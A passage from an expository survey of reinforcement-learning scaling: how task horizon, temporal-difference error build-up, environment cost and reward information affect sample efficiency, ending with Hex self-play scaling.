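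Wang and colleagues counted training steps, and the exponent for arithmetic operations may differ because a model may write longer answers to deeper puzzles. An "and" rule also adds facts to a proof of the same depth, so the richer puzzles are larger as well as logically richer. Wang and colleagues report that the order of the exponents stays the same in checks for confounding factors of this sort. Their "depth" is the number of inferences within one answer, which is another meaning of "horizon" besides episode length and the discount rate.

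The exponent also depends on which depths the model trains on and in what order. With "and" puzzles, it was 2.36 when the model trained only on puzzles of the full depth, 1.70 when it trained on a mixture of all depths up to that one, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. Doubling the depth therefore takes 5.1, 3.2 or 2.5 times as much training, respectively, for the same final task. *h1* (2025) also increases length gradually, training models on longer and longer chains of simple problems, and reports that training can continue much further before progress stops. The exponent varied with the learning algorithm too, from 1.65 to 2.05 across three variants of the policy gradient.

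Wang and colleagues also found that training on harder logic led to larger gains on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Training on the simplest logic at a depth of 16 raised the average score by 0.5 percentage points, while training on the richest at a depth of 12 raised it by 8.1. But even the models trained on the deepest proofs did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth.

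### What learning theory says about long episodes

In *The Dependence of Sample Complexity Lower Bounds on Planning Horizon* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal posed the open problem of whether long tasks are inherently harder to learn, whatever the algorithm. In their setting, an environment has a limited number of states and actions, each episode lasts H steps, and its total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner has to find a policy whose expected return is within a small margin of the best possible. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow as some power of H.

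Wang, Du and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They constructed an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only with a power of the logarithm of H, although it would take far too much computation to run. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2021) gave a computationally efficient algorithm that also depends on H only through a power of its logarithm, and whose dependence on the numbers of states and actions is close to the best possible. In *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) gave an algorithm for which the number of episodes doesn't depend on H at all, but grows exponentially with the number of states.

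Two assumptions explain these results. The rules of the environment stay the same throughout an episode, so a longer episode contains more observations of the same rules. The total reward also never exceeds 1, so a longer episode doesn't make the return more variable. If the rules changed from step to step, or if every step could earn a full point, the horizon would matter.

However, the proofs bound the number of episodes, not the number of interactions. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 episodes whatever their length. If each lasts 10 steps, it needs 10,000 interactions, and if each lasts 1,000 steps, it needs a million. A "horizon-free" bound therefore still allows the number of interactions, and the compute to process them, to grow in proportion to H. Hilton and colleagues' theory predicts the same kind of growth at long horizons, though for a different reason, so the two results do not conflict.

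The proofs show that length alone need not reduce efficiency, but they also assume a fixed number of states, and in practice a longer task usually has more. Each empty cell in a Sudoku can stay empty or hold one of nine digits, so a puzzle with 5 empty cells has up to 100,000 positions and one with 15 has up to 10^15. A larger Hex board likewise makes the game both longer and more complicated.

They also assume a learner that explores systematically. For example, a lock might have 20 switches, each with a right and a wrong setting. The first wrong setting ends the attempt, and only opening the lock earns a reward. A learner that remembers which setting ended each attempt opens the lock within 21 tries, while one that sets the switches at random needs about a million. Most deep reinforcement learning agents explore by adding randomness to their actions, so the number of switches is a serious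 obstacle for them.

### A measure that combines length and difficulty

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure for this situation. They start from a very simple learner in an environment without chance events:

1. From its current state, the learner tries every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends. It repeats this m times and averages the returns.
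3. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then starts again from the next state.

With A possible actions, each decision takes A^k·m episodes, which equals A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon, H_eff, is the smallest value of k + log_A m at which the learner reliably finds the best policy. In an environment that lasts T steps, the learner makes T decisions and each episode takes up to T interactions, so the learner needs at most about T²·A^(H_eff) interactions.

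The number of interactions in this formula grows with the square of the task's length but exponentially with the effective horizon. The lock with 20 switches has an effective horizon of about 20, because random settings almost never open it and the learner has to search through nearly every combination. The formula therefore gives about 400 million interactions. If each correct setting earned a point, trying each setting of a switch once would show which is better. The effective horizon would then be 1, and the formula would give 800 interactions for a lock of the same length.

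A task has a long effective horizon when the consequences of good actions are hard to see, either because they come late or because random play afterwards hides them. The measure therefore combines delay with one kind of difficulty. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon length in that it is an exponent rather than an amount of experience.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments from common benchmarks, all small enough to list every state. It predicted the performance of two standard deep learning algorithms more accurately than earlier theoretical bounds did. It also predicted the effects of adding intermediate rewards or starting from a pretrained policy, neither of which changes the length of an episode. But the measure leaves out how hard it is for a network to recognise a state or represent a good policy, which may be much of what makes Procgen games and logic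 puzzles hard. Calculating it exactly also requires knowing the best actions in advance, so it is more useful for explaining results in small environments than for forecasting them in large ones. For language-model agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines on longer tasks.

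## Value learning over long horizons

The proofs that long episodes need not be harder to learn from apply to specially designed algorithms. Many practical agents instead use temporal-difference learning, a simpler method in which errors can build up over the whole horizon.

### Learning one estimate from another

Value-based methods learn a function Q(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. To learn Q, the learner goes through transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each transition it computes a target,

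r + γ·max Q̄(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount rate, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the same network. The learner then moves Q(s, a) closer to the target. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error.

This method can learn from any transition, however old and whichever policy produced it, while policy gradient methods mostly need fresh experience. But only the reward r in the target is observed. The rest is the network's own estimate, which may be wrong.

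Suppose an agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting. One step from the goal, the correct value is −1. If the network's estimate is −0.9, the target for the state before it is −1.9 instead of −2, so even a network that fits this target perfectly copies the error. If every further step back adds another 0.1, the estimate is off by 100 when the agent is 1,000 steps from the goal. Random errors would partly cancel out, but taking the maximum over actions favours those the network overestimates, so the errors tend to point the same way.

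Discounting limits how much error accumulates. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step levels off at a total of 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10, but a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park suggests that this build-up of errors is why researchers almost never set γ above 0.999.

Next-token prediction does not copy its errors into its targets, because the targets come from the text. A bad prediction for one token does not change the target for the next. A policy gradient method can also avoid copying errors by using the return that actually followed an action, but this makes its updates noisier. The difference matters for scaling because more data averages out noise but does not remove an error that a learner keeps copying into its own targets.

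### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested for this build-up with a simulated combination lock. The lock has H states in a row, each with one right action that moves the agent forward and one wrong action that sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it learns from a dataset that covers right and wrong actions equally throughout the lock.

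One experiment compared ordinary one-step learning with 64-step learning, which adds up the rewards over 64 steps before it uses an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in one-step learning but only about 64 in 64-step learning.

As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the success rate of one-step learning fell faster than that of the other method. Both methods had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones, and their errors grew with distance from the end. Each estimate agreed well with the next even though the whole chain had drifted from the true values. A researcher who watched only the training error would have missed the problem. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the older copy of the network helped little or not at all.

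Longer locks also have more right answers to memorise, but this cannot explain the gap between the methods, because both had to learn the same values. However, 64-step learning's main drawback did not arise in this test. A multi-step return includes whatever the recorded agent did along the way, so later mistakes in the recording make a good first action look bad. In the 64-step dataset, every sequence consisted of either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so a right first action was never followed by a wrong one.

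### Four robot tasks and a billion transitions

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data could overcome long horizons in harder tasks. In one task, a simulated robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, it presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agents trained offline, on fixed datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, the largest 1,000 times the usual size. Scripted robots produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places.

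To keep other problems out of the experiment, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that the data did not prepare them for. Of the four standard methods they tested, two use temporal-difference learning, one estimates values without it, and one only imitates the recorded behaviour.

None of the four mastered all the tasks, and none ever reached a test goal with the eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, a standard temporal-difference method called SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with 1 million transitions, 19% with 10 million, 19% with 100 million and 16% with 1 billion. It usually solved one of the five test goals and never solved the other four, even with 1 billion transitions. In the maze, its success rate rose from 3% with 1 million transitions to 36% with 100 million, but 1 billion brought no clear further gain.

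Larger networks did not remove the limit either. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train. They did somewhat better on some tasks and sometimes did worse, but mastered none. Transformers, larger batches and other learning rates did not solve the problem across the tasks.

One weakness of the experiment is that the agents trained for 5 million updates whatever the size of the dataset. At 1,024 transitions per update, they went through the largest dataset about five times and the smallest about 5,000 times, so the curves show the effect of more data without more compute. Park and colleagues partly addressed this by training five times longer on the largest datasets, which helped in the maze but made no significant difference on the other tasks.

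The same methods generally scaled well on versions with only two cubes or 16 buttons, which shows that the scripted data can be good enough. This is weaker evidence about the horizon, because the easier versions are also less complicated. A puzzle with 16 lights has about 65,000 possible patterns, while one with 24 has almost 17 million. Comparing methods on the same task is more informative.

### Shortening the horizon

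The simplest change was to give SAC+BC multi-step returns, as in the lock. Park and colleagues used 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. They also developed SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both the value function and the policy:

1. A network trained by imitation proposes 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps ahead.
2. A value function trained on multi-step returns scores them, and the agent adopts the best one.
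3. A second imitation network chooses actions that lead to the subgoal.

A variant, double SHARSA, also uses a value function to choose among 32 candidate actions. The table gives success rates after training on a billion transitions, or 100 million for the maze. "Hierarchical imitation" uses the two imitation networks without a value function.

| Task | One-step SAC+BC | Multi-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
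|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% | 98% |
| 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% | 72% |
| Maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% | 68% |

In the puzzles and the maze, using multi-step returns raised success by 20 to 55 percentage points, with network size and the rest of the training objective unchanged. This is strong evidence that long chains of estimates were limiting the standard method's performance.

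The cube results don't fit this explanation. Multi-step returns made no difference there, and the best result came from a method that learns no values. Imitation without subgoals also scored 0%, so the obstacle seems to have been learning which action leads towards a distant goal. Park and colleagues treat this difficulty as a separate effect of the horizon on the policy.

The gains also depended on having enough data. With 1 million transitions on the 20-button puzzle, one-step SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time, while the multi-step version and SHARSA almost never did. With 10 million, one-step SAC+BC succeeded 19% of the time, the multi-step version 40% and SHARSA 95%. A researcher who compared the methods only at 1 million transitions, the usual amount, would have chosen one-step SAC+BC, which barely improved with more data.

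In these tasks, a longer horizon therefore lowers the best performance that one-step learning can reach. In the MNIST task, by contrast, it only added noise, which more data could average out. Park and colleagues fitted no scaling law, so this limit on performance is an observation within a certain range of data and compute. Shortening the horizon did not remove every limit. SHARSA's success with the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to 1 billion transitions, and no method mastered all four tasks. Multi-step returns also shorten the chain only by a constant factor. If a task becomes 50 times longer, a 50-step learner has as many links in its chain as a one-step learner had in the original task.

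### Where value learning scales predictably

Other experiments with temporal-difference learning have found regular scaling laws. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) used 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand or a four-legged robot walk. Their agents collected data as they learned. The main variable was the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of times the learner updates its network per environment interaction. With a higher ratio, an agent learns more from each interaction but uses more compute.

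For a fixed network size, they fitted the number of interactions needed to reach a given return as

D = D_min · (1 + (σ/σ₀)^(−α)).

D_min is the minimum amount of data the agent needs, however many updates it makes. In ten of the tasks, it ranged from about 24,000 interactions for swinging up a pole to 380,000 for making a humanoid stand. It was 68 million for a robot arm pushing an object, the only task from the Isaac Gym benchmark. The constants σ₀ and α determine how quickly extra updates reduce the data needed beyond D_min.

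In the four tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, σ₀ is 4.02 and α is 0.69, so raising the ratio σ from 1 to 8 reduces the data D from 3.61 to 1.62 times D_min, a saving of 55%. Compute is 10·N·B·σ·D, where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. It rises only about 1.8 times, because D falls and the best batch size also falls, as σ^(−0.33). The tradeoff is worse on tasks from the DeepMind Control benchmark, where the fitted constants give 28% less data for about 2.2 times the compute.

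More frequent updates require a smaller batch because they make the network overfit to old experience. They also lower the best learning rate, since many large updates leave the network less able to fit later targets. Rybkin and colleagues found that results were worse when they tuned both settings for one ratio of updates to data and kept them for all others.

They also combined data and compute into a single budget, with weights chosen to approximate training time. In DeepMind Control, the best ratio of updates to interactions falls as the budget to the power −0.53, so with ten times the budget the agent should make only about 30% as many updates per interaction. They tested such laws by leaving the two largest budgets out of the fit, and predicted the best ratios for those budgets well. But their networks were fairly small, and they call for tests over several orders of magnitude of compute.

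Fu and colleagues extended this work by also varying network size, and fitted a joint law for dividing compute between a larger network and more updates. Large batches make small networks overfit, so the largest useful batch grows with the network. It shrinks as the learner makes more updates per interaction. Beyond the largest useful batch, the temporal-difference error on the training data keeps falling while overfitting gets worse, so a low training error doesn't mean that the values are right, as in the combination lock.

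### How both results can be true

Rybkin and colleagues predicted the resources needed to reach returns that their agents achieved. In the other group's eight-cube task, one-step SAC+BC never reached a goal, so there is no data requirement to fit. Such a law can be accurate for every task an agent can learn without showing which tasks it will fail to learn.

The tasks also differ in how late rewards arrive. Most of Rybkin and colleagues' tasks have episodes of up to 1,000 steps, comparable with the robot arm tasks, but a walking robot receives a reward at almost every step. The algorithm can therefore learn which movements are good without passing information through hundreds of value estimates. Park and colleagues gave a reward only for reaching the goal, so the information had to pass from the goal back to the earliest steps.

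Learning from new experience may also help, because an agent that overestimates an action will try it, see the result and correct the estimate, which an offline agent cannot do. But errors accumulated in the combination lock even with full coverage, so poor data is not the whole explanation.

In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park accepts that value-based methods can scale to more tasks but doubts that current ones scale to longer and more complicated tasks, at least beyond about 100 meaningful decisions. His supporting examples include AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota 2 program, neither of which relies on one-step temporal-difference learning. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it could partly reflect which methods developers chose to scale up. A direct test would be to delay the rewards in one of the walking tasks by different amounts and check whether the fitted data law changes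 or fails.

### When a distant goal gives little guidance

Imitation also failed with the cubes, and errors in value estimates cannot explain this because imitation doesn't use value estimates. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026) offers a possible reason. Its agents became worse at reaching nearby goals after training on distant ones. The study attributes the decline to how much a goal reveals about the next action, since distance alone did not explain it.

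Suppose a robot has to move three cubes and the recorded demonstrations do so in every order equally often. If the training goal is the state just after the first move, it shows which cube to pick up. If the goal is the final state, any cube could come first, so the goal doesn't help the robot choose. The study proves that, for fixed intervals, a later state never reveals more about the current action than an earlier state does, and that it reveals less when different routes lead to the same later state.

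A value function can supply some of the missing guidance, and the reinforcement learning agents in the study were less affected than the imitation learners. But with discounting, this guidance also weakens as the goal gets farther away. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away and by 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

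Two findings support focusing on how much a goal reveals about the action rather than how far away it is. Agents could still perform well when their training included some distant goals among many near ones. Every method got worse when the researchers replaced some goals with unrelated states, which reveal nothing about the action. Agents trained on less informative goals also reacted less to changes in the goal, even when it was close.

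This account fits the results with eight cubes, where imitation succeeded only after Park and colleagues added subgoals 50 steps ahead. The study's own remedy was to train a teacher on nearby goals and make the main agent copy both the teacher's actions and how those actions change with the state. Adding the second kind of copying raised success at moving three cubes from 4% to 30%, but at moving four cubes only from 0% to 3%.

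## What an environment interaction costs and teaches

Scaling laws for single agents count only the network's arithmetic as compute and leave out the resources needed to run the environment. Research on sample efficiency counts interactions but ignores the size of the network that learns from them. Hilton and colleagues include both network size and the number of interactions in one formula.

### The environment as part of the budget

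They express the environment's cost per interaction as N_e, the number of parameters in a network that would cost the same. Training a network of N parameters on E interactions then costs, in suitable units,

(N + N_e)·E.

Suppose N_e is 1 million. A network with 20,000 parameters then uses 1.02 million units per interaction, and one ten times as big uses 1.2 million, only 18% more. The table applies the fit for easy StarPilot to a budget of 5·10^13 units.

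| Parameters | Interactions the budget pays for | Intrinsic performance, relative to the third row |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 49 million | 3% |
| 200,000 | 42 million | 41% |
| 1 million | 25 million | 100% |
| 5 million | 8 million | 32% |

The smallest network gets the most experience but performs by far the worst. Nearly all of its budget is used to run the environment, yet even unlimited interactions would raise its performance only to about 7%, because it is too small to learn much from them.

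The best size comes from the same minimisation as before, with one new factor:

(1 + N_e/N)·α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c/E)^(α_E).

The factor 1 + N_e/N is 2 when the network and the environment use the same amount of compute, 1.1 when the network uses ten times as much, and 1.01 when it uses a hundred times as much. At 1.01 the factor hardly matters, and the best size grows with the budget at the old exponent. At the table's budget, the best StarPilot network has about 800,000 parameters if the environment uses no compute, 840,000 if N_e is 100,000, and 1.07 million if N_e is 1 million.

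A network that uses much less compute than its environment is the right choice only when the compute budget is tiny. On this fit, 20,000 parameters would be best for an agent limited to about 13,000 interactions, and Hilton and colleagues had to leave the first 3 million interactions out of the fit. They conclude that such a network is usually inefficient, "at least when training from scratch".

Their closed formula for the compute budget at which each network size is best seems to contain an error. It sets intrinsic performance equal to N·E, which holds only if running the environment takes no compute. For easy StarPilot, the formula understates the compute needed by about a quarter when N equals N_e, and by more for smaller networks. The rule of thumb still holds after the correction.

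### What fast simulators change

Graphics processors have made some environments very fast to simulate. *FALCON-S* (2026) describes a flight simulator that runs about a million copies of an environment at once on a single graphics card, at a total of 67 million steps per second, compared with 10,000 on a 16-core processor. An agent learning to control its altitude trained for 150 million steps in under five minutes, whereas the simulation alone would have taken over four hours on the processor. Simulation now takes less than 10% of the training time, and updating the network takes most of the rest. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports a similar shift for robots that learn from camera images. In such cases N_e is small compared with N, and the simple size law applies.

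An episode can still take a long time even when each step takes little compute. Each of the million copies advances at only about 64 steps per second, so an agent that needs 1,000 steps to earn a reward takes about 16 seconds to reach it. Adding copies gives the learner more experience of its current policy, which reduces the noise in each update but does not make the next update happen sooner.

The savings also depend on the physics. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, one graphics card ran 2.03 million steps per second when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 when it was pushing a soft object. Training on most of the heavier tasks ran nearly as fast as simulation alone, so the network accounted for little of the running time. Simulations of realistic homes are slower still. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports about 5.5 steps per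 second from each simulator, where one second of activity takes 30 steps. An episode therefore took more than five times as long as it would in a real house, and six simulators sharing a card together barely kept up with real time.

A physical robot cannot run faster than real time. An arm that makes 20 decisions per second, the rate in one of *MuJoCo Playground*'s tasks, would need 87 days of continuous operation to take the flight agent's 150 million steps. Using 87 arms would cut the time to a day, but the number of robot hours to pay for would be the same.

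Software tasks have a similar problem. In *Dockerless* (2026), a coding agent's attempt at a task averaged 2,308 seconds, including the time the model spent writing, and grading it took another 41 to 180 seconds. *RollArt* (2025) found that when a software environment timed out, resetting it took up 78% of the attempt. Resetting means downloading and starting a fresh container for the code, which a faster graphics card does not speed up. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the main delay differs from one kind of container to another, so no single fix will remove it. For these tasks, N_e in Hilton and colleagues' formula would need to cover waiting time as well as arithmetic.

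### How agents compare with people

Where interactions are hard to obtain, it matters how many an agent needs, and people are the obvious standard. In one of two rough comparisons by Hilton and colleagues, a person playing StarPilot, slowed to three frames per second, averages around 20 points after a few episodes. That is about 1,800 interactions, or ten minutes of play. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to do as well, about 10,000 times as many.

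For Dota 2, they guess that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match an infinitely wide network trained for 5 billion interactions. By that estimate, the agent needs 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person, or about 50,000 hours.

Hilton and colleagues do not consider the StarPilot comparison fair, because much of the challenge in Procgen is learning to recognise objects on a screen, which people can already do. They think the Dota 2 comparison may be fairer, because the game is harder and the agent gets structured information about it instead of an image, but people still bring a lot of intuition to the game. The networks in both games started from random parameters, and the gap should be smaller for a network that has already learned useful representations. The figures for both agents are also extrapolations.

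So the ratios reflect both a person's earlier experience and any difference in how fast people and networks learn, and nobody has separated the two. Pretraining narrows the gap by supplying earlier experience, which is different from learning faster from each new example. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

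### At most one bit per episode

Another possible reason for the huge numbers is that rewards carry little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes a test with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than 1, and the length of the episode does not appear in it. An agent that writes a million tokens before its answer gets a pass or fail learns no more from the result than one that writes ten.

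In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares this with next-token prediction. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is needs only about 11, and Ord estimates that for most of training, the next token carries about 3 bits that the model could not have predicted. He takes 10,000 tokens as a rough minimum for an episode of long reasoning, and a text of that length would hold about 30,000 bits at that rate.

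| Success rate | Bits per episode, at most | Episodes needed per bit | Bits in a text of equal length, per bit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 2.6 million |

Ord guesses that an episode of a software task that takes a person an hour or two uses a million tokens, which makes the ratio 3 million even at a 50% success rate. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.081 bits per episode, the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Ord notes that this is a problem for anyone trying to make a competent agent reliable. CoinRun has the same problem near the end of training because its reward is all-or-nothing.

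The figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he puts at 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, and finds that the model could store about 3 bits per token. But this assumes that each parameter stores some 30 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, cites research that puts a network's capacity at 2 bits per parameter, which would allow only 0.2 bits per token. It also puts a language model's typical loss at about 1 bit per token. Replacing 3 bits with 1 or 0.2 shrinks the ratios in the table by a factor of 3 or 15, but the gap remains very large.

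Thinking Machines also give a more formal version of the argument for policy gradient methods:

1. The update is the gradient ∇log π for the whole episode, multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the reward exceeded expectations.
2. The gradient depends on what the agent did. Given the agent's current policy and its training history, it contains no information about the unknown reward function.
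3. Everything the update reveals about the reward function must therefore come through the advantage, which is a single number.
4. If that number can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the network is.

Thinking Machines tested this idea using LoRA, a method that freezes a language model and trains a small set of added parameters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, so it received at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. When the model instead learned to predict the tokens of large datasets, small versions of LoRA ran out of capacity and learning slowed. We would expect these results if rewards supply very few bits, but they cannot show how many of those bits the model absorbed.

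### Observations and partial credit

The bound depends on step 2, which concerns only information about the reward function. When a language model solves a mathematics problem on its own, it produces every token in the episode, so the grade is the only information from outside. An agent in Craftax also sees what happens after each action. It can learn that zombies cause damage or that a tunnel leads nowhere, even if its reward is the same in every episode. Thinking Machines accept that their bound may apply only to policy gradient methods. An agent that learns to predict its observations, as model-based methods require, could get much more information from an episode.

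People clearly learn from more than the final outcome. In an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. Very little of what she learned from her last one came from whether it succeeded or failed.

Rewards can also convey more than pass or fail. The 65 achievements in Craftax allow up to 65 bits per episode. AlphaZero learns from the result of each game and from a target that its search supplies for every move. The one-bit limit therefore applies to few of the games in the scaling studies and cannot be the general reason they take so much data.

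Ord points out that a language model's reward, if stored as a 32-bit number, could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some evidence suggests that even crude partial credit helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with under a billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. In all three repetitions, a reward given only for exactly matching the right answer did worse than two rewards with partial credit, even when success was measured by exact matches. The paper suggests that partial credit gives the learner more variation to compare within each group of attempts, but it does not establish this.

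### Some bits are worth more than others

A count of bits ignores how useful each bit is. Ord himself observes that it is nearly always useful to know whether an agent completed its task, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this point into a fuller reply. It argues that next-token prediction supplies many bits, but most are unrelated to any particular task and act as noise for someone who cares only about that task, whereas the single bit from a reward is entirely about the task. In support, the essay cites the speed of reinforcement learning on language models, which can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates. The essay is speculative by its own description and offers no measurements of its own.

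In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training on written solutions instead raised it to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

They argue that a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model trained on it has to store the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, the features that help correlate with reward, and the others average out over many attempts. This is plausible, but the 15-point jump probably overstates what the model learned. In another comparison, the model already scored 88% on the same kind of word problem before training, and training 13 numbers raised that to 92%. Across six sets of mathematics problems,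 most of them harder, the average rose from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% when the full model was trained.

A few bits of information can improve a model a lot because they only have to select among abilities it already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an extreme case. Picking the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about what counts as a right answer, yet the best run may score far higher than the others.

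Ord guesses that the shortage of information makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrower. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, as it did with Go, but he expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as developers scaled up pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that the gains are narrow and adds that pretraining seems to generalise well only because text covers so many tasks, but neither essay tests these claims.

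### Starting from a model that sometimes succeeds

The table of success rates also shows why the model's initial success rate matters. Patel imagines using reinforcement learning to teach an untrained model to complete "The sky is". If the model guesses at random among 100,000 tokens, each guess yields about 0.0002 bits, whereas telling it that the next word is "blue" yields almost 17 bits.

Patel adds that an agent may spend most of its training at low success rates. If each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of compute, as a power law suggests, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Pretraining on text gets the model past the lowest success rates, where rewards are nearly useless. Developers can then keep the success rate near 50% by making the tasks harder as the model improves.

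A pass-or-fail reward cannot carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a guess was right. If a model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, learning the right word is worth 1.49 bits on average, and learning whether its top guess was right is worth 1 bit. Patel originally claimed that rewards carry more information once the success rate passes 50%, but a reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site corrected this.

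A constant gap in information, however large, affects only the coefficient. For the exponent to get worse, each bit has to take more compute as training goes on, for example because harder tasks need longer episodes. Suppose episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Total compute then grows as the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute yields only ten times as many rewards, which would halve an exponent measured against compute. Ord has separately estimated that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on training compute, and an effect of this size could explain part of a shallower slope.

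## Self-play in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Agents that learn board games by self-play use nearly all their compute to produce their own training data. Neumann and Gros ran about 2,000 forward passes through their networks for every backward pass, which computes corrections to the parameters. They left the backward passes out of their compute totals.

### One slope for every Hex board

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and recorded the best rating reached at each amount of training compute. On each board, the fitted curve is flat while agents play no better than at random, then rises by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at perfect play.

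The slope of the rising part is the same for every board, but a larger board shifts it towards higher compute. Perfect play takes about 7 times as much compute for each added row, so a 9×9 board takes 7^6, or roughly 118,000, times as much as a 3×3 board. For agents on the rising part, adding a row without adding compute lowers Elo relative to perfect play by 500·log₁₀ 7, or about 420. In terms of playing strength, board size changes the coefficient of the power law but not the exponent, much as a longer horizon mostly did in the MNIST task.

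A sevenfold increase is small compared with the growth in the number of board arrangements. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. A sevenfold increase would not be enough for an agent that had to learn every position separately.

Jones also reports that each added row multiplies the compute needed for any progress beyond random play by 4 and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo. These two figures are inconsistent with the others. If each row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and for first progress by 4, the range of compute over which play improves widens by a factor of 7/4, which adds only about 120 Elo at 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The constants in the fitted formula imply a factor of about 2 for first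 progress and 270 Elo for the gap, which are consistent with each other. The same constants also give the factor of 7, so only the factor of 4 and the 500 Elo per row are doubtful.

The pattern is so regular that results on small boards can predict results on larger ones. This was the main point of the study, since experiments on small boards need far less compute. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless list the study among earlier ones that did not validate their predictions. Predicting results on a larger board from smaller ones is a real test, but it differs from forecasting the result of a training run on the same board with ten times the compute.

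### The highest random number wins

Jones compares the Hex results to a very simple game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability

n / (n + m).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the number of draws as playing strength. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. We can think of each draw as a strategy that the agent had enough compute to try, and the agent that found the best strategy wins.

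The toy model explains why only the ratio of the two players' compute matters. Its exponent is 1, so matching Hex would require the number of draws to grow as C^1.25. The model also has no equivalent of perfect play, since extra draws always help.

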